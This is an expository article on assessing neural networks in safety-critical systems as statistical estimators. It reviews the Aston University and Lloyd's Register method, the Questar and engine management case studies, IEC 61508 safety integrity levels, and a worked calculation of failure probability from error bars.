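# Assessing safety-critical neural networks as statistical estimators, and the limits of that approach

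## Neural networks, probability and safety cases

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks where nobody can write down the rule linking input to output, as in reading handwriting or controlling a non-linear industrial plant. If a wrong output could injure someone, the system containing the network is safety-critical, and an assessor has to decide whether it is safe enough before it goes into use. Since the 1990s, researchers have disagreed over what kind of evidence the assessor should base that decision on.

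The difficulty comes from the way developers build networks. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, uses a marine engine to explain it. The paper gives the first results of a joint project between Aston University and the certification company Lloyd's Register. A conventional programmer would identify the physical processes in the engine, turn them into equations and write software that solves them, in principle without ever starting an engine. A network developer records data from a real engine and fits a general-purpose model to the data. The fitting software is the same for every task, and assessors can check it by conventional means. But everything specific to the engine is in the weights, which are much harder to read than source code.

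Nabney and colleagues infer from this that the assessment of a network is necessarily statistical. "Necessarily" is a strong word here, since a function that is hard to read may still be open to mathematical proof. But the idea is appealing because, as they note, safety arguments typically take the form of limits on the probability of failure, and a statistical assessment might supply the sort of number such an argument needs.

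### Two tasks and two kinds of network

In regression the output is a continuous quantity. Bishop's handbook chapter *Neural Networks* (1996) gives the example of estimating the fraction of oil in a pipeline from the absorption of gamma beams along several paths through it. In classification the output assigns the input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) passes weighted sums of its inputs through successive layers of nonlinear units. With one such "hidden" layer, its k-th output is

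yₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ g(Σᵢ vⱼᵢ xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the v and w are weights, and g is a fixed S-shaped curve, most often the logistic sigmoid g(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). An extra input and an extra hidden unit, both fixed at 1, supply constant terms. If g were a straight line, the whole expression would collapse into a linear function of the inputs. To train an MLP, a computer starts from initial weights, often random, and changes them step by step so as to reduce a measure of error, using an efficient form of the chain rule called back-propagation to find the slope of the error with respect to each weight.

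A radial basis function (RBF) network has hidden units that respond to the distance between the input and a set of centres μⱼ. With the usual bell-shaped units of width σⱼ, and again a constant term, its output is

yₖ(x) = wₖ₀ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σⱼ²)

Training usually has two stages. The computer first sets the centres and widths using only the inputs, then finds the weights w by minimising the error. For squared error, this means solving a set of linear equations. Far from every centre, the exponentials approach zero, so the output approaches its constant term regardless of the true value there.

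With enough hidden units, either kind of network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but this does not guarantee that training on a finite set of examples will find such an approximation.

### Training as statistical estimation

Each training example pairs an input x with a target t, the value the network ought to produce. Two examples with the same x may carry different targets, because instruments are noisy or because x leaves part of the answer open. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, therefore describes the source of the data by a joint probability density and splits it into two factors:

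p(x, t) = p(t|x) p(x)

The conditional distribution p(t|x) gives the probability of each target value when the input is x. The input density p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs. Prediction requires only p(t|x), but estimating how often a system fails also requires p(x), because an error on a common input produces more failures than the same error on a rare one.

The standard error measure for regression is the squared difference between output and target, added up over the examples. With unlimited data the sum, divided by the number of examples, becomes an average over the joint density. For a network function f(x) with one output it is

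E = ½ ∫∫ [f(x) − t]² p(t|x) p(x) dt dx

Let m(x) stand for the mean of the targets at input x. Write f(x) − t as [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − t] and square it. The cross term drops out, since at any fixed x the difference m(x) − t averages to zero, and what remains is

E = ½ ∫ [f(x) − m(x)]² p(x) dx + ½ ∫ var(t|x) p(x) dx

The integral on the right measures the scatter of the targets around their own mean and does not depend on the weights. The integral on the left is never negative, and is zero only if f(x) equals m(x) wherever inputs occur. So a network that minimises squared error estimates the conditional mean of the target.

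The formula has limits that matter for safety. It places no constraint on f where p(x) is zero, so the output there depends only on the network's form and training. The error left at the minimum is the scatter averaged over all inputs, so it does not show which inputs are noisy. The mean can also mislead because, as Bishop points out, the average of several correct answers need not be correct. For example, a robot arm may reach the same point with its elbow up or down, but it misses when the elbow is halfway between. The derivation does not assume that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), but under that assumption maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed data most probable, also leads to squared error.

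For classification with two classes, let t be 1 if the input belongs to the class of interest and 0 otherwise. The mean of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so squared error already yields class probabilities. The more usual measure is cross-entropy,

E = −Σ [t ln y + (1 − t) ln(1 − y)]

with the sum running over the examples. This is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed labels, if one reads the output y as the probability that t is 1. Suppose the true probability at some input is P. The average error there is −P ln y − (1 − P) ln(1 − y). Its derivative with respect to y is −P/y + (1 − P)/(1 − y), which is zero only at y = P. For more than two classes the network has one output per class, a normalising function called softmax keeps the outputs positive and makes them sum to one, and the same conclusion holds. Richard and Lippmann (1991),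 in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, prove the result for both error measures. Nothing in the proofs depends on how many layers the network has, so they apply equally to networks far larger than those of 1991.

An output of 0.7 may therefore be correct, if the classes overlap and 70% of such inputs belong to the class. It does not show that the classifier was badly trained. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, a conference paper on dependable systems, warns against giving a network extra training on the examples it gets wrong, because that changes the distribution of the data and makes the probabilities inaccurate. He also separates inference from decision, so a designer can use the probabilities to weigh a missed tumour more heavily than a false alarm, or refer doubtful images to a human expert, without retraining the network.

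### When the estimate is good

Both results assume unlimited data, a network flexible enough to reproduce the true mean or probability, and a training run that reaches the global minimum of the error. In practice, none of these conditions is fully met. For instance, training algorithms tend to stop at a minimum near their starting point, so Nabney and colleagues recommend several runs from different random starts. This improves the odds of a good solution but doesn't prove that the best run found the global minimum.

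Richard and Lippmann tested how closely real networks estimate class probabilities. They generated data with a single input variable from distributions whose class probabilities they knew, then trained an MLP and an RBF network, each with 24 hidden units, and a polynomial network. The outputs followed the true probabilities closely, but less so with less data or smaller networks. The experiment is encouraging, but in an application with dozens of inputs nobody knows the true probabilities, so the same comparison is impossible. A weaker check is still possible, because the average of each output over the training set should be close to that class's share of the set. A network can pass this check and still be badly wrong for particular inputs.

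The class proportions in the training data must also match those in real use, or someone has to correct for the difference. The correction in Bishop's paper divides each output by the class's share of the training data, multiplies it by the class's real share and rescales the results to sum to one. If a developer trains on equal numbers of tumour and normal images, but only 1% of the people screened have a tumour, an output of 0.9 for "tumour" becomes about 0.08. The correction relies on tumour images looking the same in the clinic as they did in the training set.

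A network's generalisation is how well it predicts on inputs outside its training data. A model overfits when it reproduces the noise in its training data and so predicts worse on new inputs. Bishop's 1996 chapter illustrates overfitting with polynomials, whose coefficients correspond to a network's weights. He took 11 points from the curve 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx) and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A straight line fitted the curve poorly and a cubic fitted it well. A tenth-order polynomial has 11 coefficients, so it passed through all 11 points exactly, but it oscillated wildly between them. As the order rose, the error on the 11 points fell steadily, while the error on a new sample from the same source was lowest for the cubic and then grew.

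Developers therefore fit the weights on a training set and use a separate validation set to compare candidate networks, such as ones with different numbers of hidden units. (The 1996 chapter calls the validation set a test set, an older usage.) The winning network's validation error tends to understate its true error, since it may have won partly by luck on those particular examples. For a fair estimate of performance, developers need a test set that they used for neither fitting nor selection. Even that estimate holds only when inputs occur in roughly the same proportions as in the test set.

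### Safety cases and integrity levels

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997), a master's thesis from the Aston project, reproduces the account that Lloyd's Register worked with, which calls for a "clear, comprehensive, convincing and defensible argument" and covers people and procedures as well as equipment. The people preparing a safety case first set out which safety functions the installation needs and how reliable each must be. They then identify the hazards, estimate how often each would occur, compare the resulting risk with agreed criteria and show that they have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. A neural network is one component among many in this argument, and someone has to supply a figure for its reliability.

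A safety function is an action that prevents harm, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Each occasion that calls for the action is a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails to perform the action when a demand occurs. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, sorts the required probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) sets out the range of probabilities for each level, but otherwise disputes most attempts to give software a failure rate.

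| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures come from the standard's second edition, published in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third. The bands apply to the whole safety function. If a network reads the pressure sensor and a valve then closes, failures of the sensor, the network and the valve all count toward the same limit.

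The two columns measure different things. A product manual from the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs draws the line between them at one demand a year. Below that rate, the measure is the probability that the function fails when needed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the required probability depends on how often demands arise and how often the harm may occur. Suppose the pressure climbs too high once every two years and the operator can tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years. The valve system may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which puts the function in SIL 3.

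A function in high-demand or continuous operation has a limit per hour instead. The two scales nearly agree at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure probability of 10⁻³ on a yearly demand equals about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, close to the SIL 3 ceiling in the right-hand column. The scales diverge quickly at other demand rates. A network that steers a machine might produce an output every second, or 3,600 an hour. If every wrong output were dangerous, the SIL 3 ceiling would limit the error probability to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per output. A claim that a network is "99.99% reliable" therefore has no meaning for a safety case until someone states what it is a percentage of.

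Researchers have proposed three ways of showing that a network meets such a target. The Aston and Lloyd's Register group would model the failure probability using the network's estimate of p(t|x) and an estimate of p(x). Others would run the finished system on a large number of realistic demands, count the failures, and work out how high its failure probability could still be. Still others would analyse the network, looking for proof or other direct evidence of what it computes across whole regions of its input.

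## Assessing a network as a statistical estimator: the Aston and Lloyd's Register method

Lloyd's Register had a commercial reason to want its own method for assessing neural networks. The company had sold certification since 1760, mostly to the marine industry, and by the mid-1990s it also assessed safety-related software. Paven (1996), a master's thesis that shares its title with Fischer's, reports the first year of a planned three-year project. Paven describes networks as a potential new market where it would pay to be first. He also notes that if a system failed under conditions for which Lloyd's Register had certified it, the company's credibility would suffer and it could be liable. The company needed guidelines that its software assessors could apply without being network specialists, and Aston University supplied the knowledge of networks.

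### Why the assessment has to be statistical

Paven justifies statistical assessment on the grounds that developers turn to a network when they cannot write down the function they want. The only record of the right answers is a finite set of noisy measurements. Paven concludes that nobody can ensure, even in principle, that the outputs match the true function exactly, and that any result about their accuracy must be probabilistic. This seems to be a better reason than the difficulty of reading the weights, because an assessor who understood every weight would still have nothing to compare them with.

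This partly justifies the claim that assessment is "necessarily" statistical. A mathematical proof might show that a network's output never exceeds some limit, but it could not show that the output matches a real engine, since that would require an exact description of the engine. However, this argument applies only to accuracy, and some safety requirements, such as a limit on the output, do not depend on accuracy.

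Nabney and colleagues suggest that in a safety case the statistical nature of the assessment "may actually be an advantage". Source code contains no estimate of how often it will be wrong, but a classification network can output class probabilities, and a regression network can come with error bars, which are intervals around each prediction meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. If these probabilities and error bars are accurate and the assessor knows how often each kind of input occurs, the assessor should be able to calculate a failure probability. Paven proposes such a calculation in an appendix.

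Nabney and colleagues also argue that conventional engineering depends on data more than people tend to admit. Control theory can prove that a linear controller keeps a linear system stable. But to build a real controller, an engineer has to estimate some properties of the plant from measurements, and often approximates a non-linear plant with a linear model. The proof then no longer strictly applies, so designers leave large safety margins. On this view, the same problem is just more obvious with networks. Networks may even have an advantage, because developers can quantify many of the assumptions behind them and test those assumptions before deployment.

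### The compiler analogy

Nabney and colleagues compare the software that trains and runs a network to a compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Training corresponds to compilation, and the trained weights correspond to machine code.

Under this analogy, the assessor can use conventional methods for the training software and needs the statistical assessment only for the weights. The training software should be easier to certify than a compiler, since compilers for languages of a reasonable size are large and complicated. By contrast, the developers of Questar, the sleep monitor in the first case study, wrote an estimated 700 lines of code for all of their network software.

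However, a network has no obvious counterpart to source code in this analogy. Machine code is also hard to read, but an assessor can usually read the program it came from. In a network the training data take the place of that program, and reading thousands of measurements will not show whether the network will learn the right function. Nabney and colleagues partly accept this. They treat the data as part of the "program" and want developers to control the data as strictly as other project documents. They also want a record of the random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training and splitting the data. Without the seeds, a second training run on the same data may produce different weights, and nobody can confirm the original results.

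### Which networks the method covers

The project covered MLPs and RBF networks used for regression or classification. Nabney and colleagues say these made up roughly 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control, the areas that mattered most to Lloyd's Register. Paven calls the figure an approximate estimate, and neither work gives a source for it.

Paven excluded neural controllers, which choose the control action themselves. The right action does not appear in the training data, so developers have to train such networks differently, and stability results existed only for special cases. Paven notes that live systems more often used a network as a model of the plant inside a conventional controller, which the method does cover. He also excluded recurrent networks, which contain loops, because validating them raised too many open research questions.

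The third main exclusion was modelling non-stationary time series, which are measurements over time from a source that changes, such as an engine that wears. A model of such a series has to keep adjusting its weights after installation, so the network in use is no longer the one the assessor examined. The guidelines call only for a system to detect changes in the source and alert its users.

Paven also left out unsupervised methods, which look for structure in inputs that have no targets, because Lloyd's Register rarely met them. This exclusion is awkward because the failure probability depends on the input density p(x), and estimating p(x) is an unsupervised task. Paven acknowledges that the guidelines did not yet cover models of the input density. The project therefore had no agreed way to assess one of the two quantities its calculation needed.

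### What the assessor checks

The guidelines keep two principles from conventional software assessment. The assessor checks that the developers worked in a controlled and planned way, and that the finished network passes its tests and meets its specification. Nabney and colleagues consider neither check sufficient on its own. They generally leave the choice of technique to the developers.

Lloyd's Register kept the guidelines confidential, but Paven published the good-practice rules from which the project derived them. These rules give a fair idea of what an assessor would look for. The 1997 paper divides the work into six stages: problem definition, data collection, preliminary data analysis, model development, integration, and operation and maintenance. Paven lists model validation as a separate stage before integration. In both versions, developers may have to return to an earlier stage,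 because they cannot predict a network's accuracy before training and testing it.

For the same reason, the problem definition cannot contain a full functional specification. Paven still asks the developers to list the expected range of each input, the inputs and outputs that could lead the equipment into an unsafe state, the largest acceptable errors and the required safety integrity level (SIL). His example of a suitable failure rate is at most one major failure per 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which lies on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The limits can vary with the operating conditions. For instance, error bars might have to stay within 1% of the predicted value above 100°C and within 5% elsewhere. Paven thinks the hard part is translating a failure of the plant into a limit on the network's error bars, especially when other software processes the output before it reaches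 the plant.

Data collection and pre-processing can take up to 40% of the development time. The assessor asks where the data came from, whether the developers collected them all under the same conditions, and whether those conditions match the intended use. The data should include examples of every relevant way the equipment can fail. They should also be dense enough, which becomes difficult as the number of inputs grows. Paven divides the range of each input into ten intervals, which gives 10 boxes for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰ for ten. A developer would want at least one example per box to estimate the input density, but he says developers generally have fewer than 10,000 examples. They have to make up much of the shortfall with knowledge of the system from other sources, such as limits on how sharply the output can change.

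During preliminary analysis, developers look for faults in the data and risk introducing new ones. If they discard extreme values as errors, they may remove the only examples of a rare failure, and the network will have to extrapolate when that failure occurs. Missing values can also carry information. A sensor that returns no reading above a certain level will leave gaps at the times that matter most. The assessor therefore wants to see what the developers removed or filled in, and why.

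Developers start with a simple linear model. If it works, they do not need a network, and if it fails, it serves as a benchmark. They then train several networks and compare them on the validation set. Paven also recommends combining different networks. He cites Partridge and Yates, who trained 500 networks on a classification task. The best single network was right 98.40% of the time, and a majority vote among the best 15, all of them MLPs, reached 98.48%. Replacing the top five with weaker RBF networks raised this to 98.51%, apparently because the different kinds of network made different mistakes. Paven considers this important when very high accuracy is required. But the error rate only fell from 1.60% to 1.49%, or by about 7%, whereas moving up one safety integrity level requires a 90% reduction.

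He also gives a rule of thumb for the size of the training set in two-class problems:

N = W/ε

N is the minimum number of training examples for an MLP, W is the number of weights and ε is the highest acceptable error rate on the test set. An MLP with ten inputs, six hidden units and one output has 73 weights, counting those for the constant terms. An error rate of 1% would require 7,300 examples, which is feasible, but a rate of 10⁻⁴ would require 730,000. This is only a rule of thumb, and not every classification error is dangerous, but it suggests that developers with fewer than 10,000 examples would struggle to reach the stricter integrity levels through training data alone. Paven also considered computational learning theory, which can guarantee with high probability that the true error rate stays below a target. He found that the guarantees applied only to two-class problems and usually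 required far more data than anyone could collect.

Testing covers the developers' assumptions as well as the network's accuracy. If they assumed Gaussian noise, they should check that assumption against the differences between predictions and targets. If they claim that the target lies within two standard deviations of the prediction 95% of the time, they should count how often it does in the available data. Integration is closer to ordinary software work. The developers test the pre-processing, the network and the post-processing separately, then test the connections between them.

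An assessor remains concerned with a network after it is installed. Nabney and colleagues want safety-critical systems to include novelty detection, which flags inputs from regions where the training data were sparse or absent. They take the idea from Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which examines how a network's reliability varies with the novelty of its inputs. Operators should also compare predictions with actual values where they can, and retrain the network when its performance declines. Paven adds that a copy of an approved network may be unreliable in a different environment. Anyone who installs a copy elsewhere should first show that the two environments match, or retrain and retest it.

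### Questar

The first case study was Questar, a finished product that Oxford University developed with Oxford Instruments to help clinicians diagnose sleep disorders from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Clinicians previously divided the recording into 30-second intervals and assigned a stage of sleep to each by hand. This took about an hour for one night, and the result was partly subjective. Paven says that 80% agreement between two clinicians counts as very good. Questar analyses a night in ten seconds and produces a score for every second of sleep.

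Questar summarises each second of the EEG by the coefficients of a linear formula that predicts each value from earlier ones. The coefficients are the inputs to a classifier with three classes: wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement sleep and the deepest stage of sleep. The software then converts the classifier's outputs into a wakefulness score between −1 and 1.

The two accounts of the project differ on which kind of network the classifier used. According to Nabney and colleagues, the developers used RBF networks, which performed significantly better than linear models. According to Paven, the developers tried RBF networks but left them out of the final design because these networks needed more hidden units and ran too slowly. He describes a design with two MLPs, one for normal signals and one for signals corrupted by, for example, muscle activity, and another network that switches between them.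 He gives more detail and a reason for rejecting RBF networks, so his version is probably the more accurate. But he also co-wrote the 1997 paper, and neither work mentions the discrepancy. The choice of network has some bearing on safety, since the two kinds can behave quite differently far from the training data.

The assessors thought the developers had generally done good technical work. The developers had searched systematically for the best combination of pre-processing and network size, and had kept script files so that others could repeat the experiments. Nabney and colleagues call the testing "commendably thorough". It included a comparison of 7,200 samples with charts prepared by hand and diagnostic tests under clinical conditions, and the results correlated with the judgements of two experts. However, the paper does not give an error rate, the number of people the samples came from,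 or the length of each sample. The 7,200 samples would amount to two hours of sleep if each was one second long, or 60 hours if each was 30 seconds long.

The developers wrote a functional specification early on but set performance targets only at the end of the project. The main developer told the assessors that the team had not used the specification much. There was also no explicit statement of who would use the system and for what.

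The data raised more serious doubts. All the recordings came from healthy young women who volunteered. Paven lists this among the project's strengths, because the developers knew from earlier work that age, sex and health do not affect the relevant features of the EEG, and used this knowledge to simplify data collection. That may be right, and the clinical tests offer some support. But Questar is for people who may have a sleep disorder, so its accuracy depends on this prior knowledge. Yet Paven found the project's documentation of prior knowledge seriously lacking. The recordings also came from different recorders, and nobody had tested how much the measurements varied between them. Paven points out that error bars would not reveal this kind of problem, because they do not account for variation missing from the training data.

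Questar's error bars also failed to generalise to new data. Its developers knew that it tended to classify novel inputs as wakefulness, but the system in use had no specific check for such inputs. An unfamiliar signal could therefore produce an ordinary-looking result with no warning to the clinician.

Finally, nobody had asked clinicians how harmful each kind of misclassification would be. The developers had trained the network on equal numbers of examples from each class and had not corrected the outputs for the real proportions. They defended this as an implicit way of giving some errors more weight than others. Paven found this justification acceptable but missing from the documentation. Without figures from clinicians, nobody could tell whether the implicit weights were sensible. The question matters even though Questar only gives advice. Paven argues that the developers should have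 treated it as safety-critical, since people with sleep disorders are often drowsy during the day and may drive.

### The engine management system

The second case study was at a much earlier stage. Aston was working with the company SAGEM on a network to help control car engines. When an engine is not idling, its management system looks up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables, using variables such as load, speed and temperature. Engineers fill in the tables by running an engine in a steady state and adjusting the settings until they are satisfied. Each variable typically has 16 bands, so a table for two variables has 256 cells, many of them without measurements. The existing software fills the gaps by linear interpolation, which produces abrupt changes of slope. The project aimed to replace the interpolation with a network, but at the time of the assessment the developers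 had only shown that this was feasible for part of the problem.

The assessors again found good technical work, including a "particularly thorough exploration of suitable error bars". But the developers had not fully specified the performance they needed. They had identified the main objectives without ranking them, and the choice of error measure depends on that ranking because performance, emissions, economy and ease of driving conflict. The developers had also scattered their findings from the early data analysis through notebooks, and the assessors struggled to trace features of the design back to the requirements.

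They had also assumed that the measurement noise was Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, but had not checked whether this was true or how much it mattered to the network. The assumption affects the error bars more than the predictions, which estimate the conditional mean either way. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is three times as large in one half of the operating range as in the other, and the engine spends equal time in each. Error bars of two standard deviations, based on the average variance, would contain about 93% of all measurements, which is close enough to 95% to pass a casual check. In the noisier half, however, they would contain only about 86%, so nearly three times as many measurements as intended would fall outside them.

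### How far the case studies support the conclusion

Nabney and colleagues conclude that developers who build a network methodically and test it properly should be able to validate and verify it about as effectively as conventional software. Paven's thesis goes slightly further and says "at least" as effectively. Both works accept that a formal proof of correctness is generally not feasible, but they say the same of conventional software.

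The case studies do show that the assessment was practical. People from Lloyd's Register helped assess two real projects, and the assessments revealed specific technical weaknesses as well as poor paperwork. Nabney and colleagues are also right that many conventional programs have inadequate specifications and documentation. The lead engineers on both projects found the assessment useful and the procedure convincing. Nabney and colleagues take this as a sign that the field is likely to accept the method, which seems optimistic based on the views of two engineers, particularly as Aston was running one of the projects.

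The evidence that the method can validate a finished network is much weaker. Validation means checking a product against its specification, and neither specification contained a numerical target. Nabney and colleagues attribute this partly to developers not knowing at the start what accuracy they can achieve. They suggest deriving minimum requirements from the safety argument and making the specification more precise after the feasibility stage. This is sensible advice, but neither project had followed it, so the assessors could not test it. They also did not assess any conventional software for comparison or track how often the two systems failed. The claim of comparable effectiveness is therefore a judgement by experienced people, not an experimental result.

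The suggestion that statistics gives networks an advantage in safety cases is also poorly supported. That advantage depends on reliable probabilities, but in Questar the error bars did not hold on new data, and in the engine project they rested on an untested assumption. Neither assessment produced a failure probability. Nabney and colleagues acknowledge that few useful tests of data quality existed, and that assessors had to use rules of thumb for parts of the guidelines, a reliance they consider undesirable at the highest levels of integrity. They left the question of how to fit networks into safety integrity levels to later work. The case studies give reasonable grounds for auditing how developers build networks, but they do not show that such an audit can support a numerical safety claim.

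### What became of the project

Nabney and colleagues presented the work as "initial results" at the SafeComp 97 conference in York in September 1997. By then they were also working on safety integrity levels, neural controllers, better quantitative tests and ways to measure data quality. Fischer's thesis (1997) covers the second year, when he had a new project manager at Lloyd's Register, Peter Scharbach. The company paid his tuition fees. The thesis deals only with MLPs and RBF networks, and a shorter part of it discusses how developers could obtain a safety case for a network. As these works describe it, the method does not cover neural controllers or recurrent networks.

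*Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) cites a 2000 report by Nabney and others from Aston University and Lloyd's Register. The report has the same title as the 1997 paper, so it may be a reissue rather than an account of new results. Kurd and Kelly, who prefer to set safety requirements for the network's behaviour, wrote that networks in safety-critical systems were still limited to advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for them.

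## Calculating a failure probability from error bars

Paven found no existing technique for calculating the failure probability of a regression network. He offered the one in his appendix only as a basis for further work. A year later Fischer made it the centre of his chapter on safety cases.

### Undetected failures

Suppose a network predicts a quantity t, such as the speed of an engine, from inputs x. Paven divides all possible combinations of x and t into a normal region and a failure region. In the simplest case the boundary between them is a fixed value of t, but it could also change with the inputs. His example of a fixed boundary is the maximum revolutions per minute an engine can endure before it breaks down, which is the same in every gear.

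The network supplies a prediction and an error bar, which Paven draws two standard deviations to either side of the prediction. If any part of the bar lies in the failure region, he counts a possible failure as detected. A failure goes undetected when the true value is in the failure region but the whole error bar is in the safe region.

At any one input, the chance of an undetected failure is the part of p(t|x) that falls in the failure region, or zero if the network flags that input. Weighting these chances by how often each input occurs gives the overall probability:

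P = ∫∫ p(t|x) p(x) dt dx

where the integral covers only the combinations of x and t that are undetected failures.

With Gaussian noise, the integral over t is easy. Let c be the failure boundary, y the prediction and σ the standard deviation at a given input, and let z = (c − y)/σ be the distance from the prediction to the boundary in standard deviations. Write Q(z) for the chance that a Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. Q(2) is about 0.023, Q(3) about 0.00135 and Q(6) about 10⁻⁹. The integral over x is harder, because nobody has a formula for how often each input occurs. Paven replaces it with an average over N representative inputs, such as those in the test set:

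P ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Q(zᵢ)

The sum includes only inputs with zᵢ above 2, since the network flags the others. The average needs no explicit weights because common inputs already appear more often in a representative set.

No term in this formula can exceed Q(2), so P can never be more than 2.3%, however poor the predictions are. A very inaccurate network whose error bars correctly reflected its inaccuracy would flag most of its inputs and so have few undetected failures. An assessor therefore also needs to know how often the network raises a false alarm. Paven points out that the same method can be used to calculate this rate, and that false alarms may be costly.

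The calculation also treats all the scatter in the targets as real variation in the equipment. If some of the scatter comes from the instruments that recorded the training data, a target above the boundary may be a bad reading from a healthy engine, and the calculation will overstate the danger. Paven's proposal does not separate measurement error from real variation.

### Fischer's Monte Carlo version

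Fischer keeps the same integral but estimates it with simulated inputs. He first fits a model to the input density, probably a mixture model, which adds together several simple densities:

p(x) = Σⱼ P(j) p(x|j)

Each p(x|j) is a Gaussian with its own centre and width, and P(j) is its share of the total. A mixture is a compromise between a single Gaussian, which would often have the wrong shape, and a histogram, which needs far too much data when there are many inputs. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any continuous density, and the standard expectation-maximisation algorithm fits it quickly.

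He then uses Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an integral from randomly chosen points. In its basic form, N points spread evenly over a volume V give

∫ f dV ≈ V⟨f⟩ ± V √[(⟨f²⟩ − ⟨f⟩²)/N]

where f is the function to integrate and the angle brackets denote an average over the points. Fischer warns that the term after the ± sign is only a rough guide to the error.

Evenly spread points are wasteful here. If the plant uses half the range of each of ten inputs, only about one point in a thousand will land in the region where the plant operates. It is more efficient to draw the inputs from the mixture model and average Q(z) over them. This is Paven's formula with simulated inputs instead of recorded ones.

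### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, except for the failure boundary of 1.6, which comes from Paven's illustration. The network outputs σ = 0.1 for every input, so its error bars extend 0.2 either side of the prediction. It makes only three different predictions.

| Share of inputs | Prediction | Error bar | Chance that the target exceeds 1.6 if σ is 0.1 | The same chance if σ is really 0.15 |
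|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8% | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| 2% | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 (flagged) | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The network flags the inputs in the bottom row, so they contribute nothing to the undetected rate. The other two rows give

P = 0.90 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.08 × 1.35 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

Almost all of this failure probability comes from the 8% of inputs with a prediction of 1.3. If each input counts as one demand, the probability falls in the SIL 3 band, close to its stricter end.

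Now suppose the true standard deviation is 0.15, but the network still outputs 0.1. The predictions, error bars and flags stay the same, but the undetected rate rises about 17 times, to about 1.85 × 10⁻³, which falls in the SIL 2 band. Underestimating the standard deviation can also prevent inputs from being flagged. If the network had output 0.15, the error bars around 1.3 would have reached exactly 1.6, and any larger standard deviation would have flagged those inputs too.

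An error in the input density affects the result less in this example. If 16% of the inputs, rather than 8%, had a prediction of 1.3, the undetected rate would only double. The result is proportional to the share of each kind of input, but it depends on σ through the tail of a Gaussian, which falls extremely fast.

### From the result to an integrity level

Fischer wants to attach a safety integrity level to the network by treating the calculated probability as a probability of failure on demand, but the integral gives a probability per input. The two agree only if each input corresponds to one demand on the safety function and p(x) describes the inputs that occur on those demands. An example would be a network that an operator consults once before each start-up.

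Many networks monitor a plant continuously. A demand then arises only when the plant enters a dangerous state, so the relevant figure is the share of dangerous states that the network misses. In the example, 0.33% of all inputs have a target above 1.6, and the network flags most of them because they belong to the group with a prediction of 1.5. It misses 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ out of 3.3 × 10⁻³, or about 3.3%, which reaches only SIL 1. If the true σ is 0.15, it misses about 27% and does not reach any SIL.

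In continuous operation at one input a second, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per input gives about 0.4 undetected failures an hour, which is tens of thousands of times above the SIL 1 ceiling. The same calculation can therefore lead to SIL 3, SIL 1 or no level, depending on what counts as a demand. Fischer's chapter does not discuss this choice, which affects the result here more than the error in σ does.

The result also assumes that operators act on every flag. In the example, only 16% of flagged inputs are real failures, so operators may start to ignore them. If they ignored every flag, the rate of failures without a response would be about 30 times the calculated figure.

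### Sampling without target values

According to Paven, one advantage of the calculation is that it needs no target values. Measured targets are often scarce and expensive, while a computer can draw any number of inputs from a model of the input density. In the worked example, using the exact Gaussian tail for each input, about 1,150 simulated inputs would bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. Drawing a random target for each input and counting the undetected failures would take over 900,000 draws to reach the same precision.

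The calculation assumes a Gaussian tail, and simulating more inputs does not test that assumption. In the second version of the example, where the true σ is 0.15, a million more inputs would only bring the estimate closer to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, while the true rate is 1.85 × 10⁻³. The Monte Carlo error shrinks as N grows, which could give an assessor unwarranted confidence in the answer. Checking whether p(t|x) is right requires measured targets, which the calculation does not use.

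Paven's separate check, which counts how many measured targets fall within the error bars, would easily reveal the mistake in the example. With a true σ of 0.15, about 18 of every 100 targets would lie outside the error bars instead of 5.

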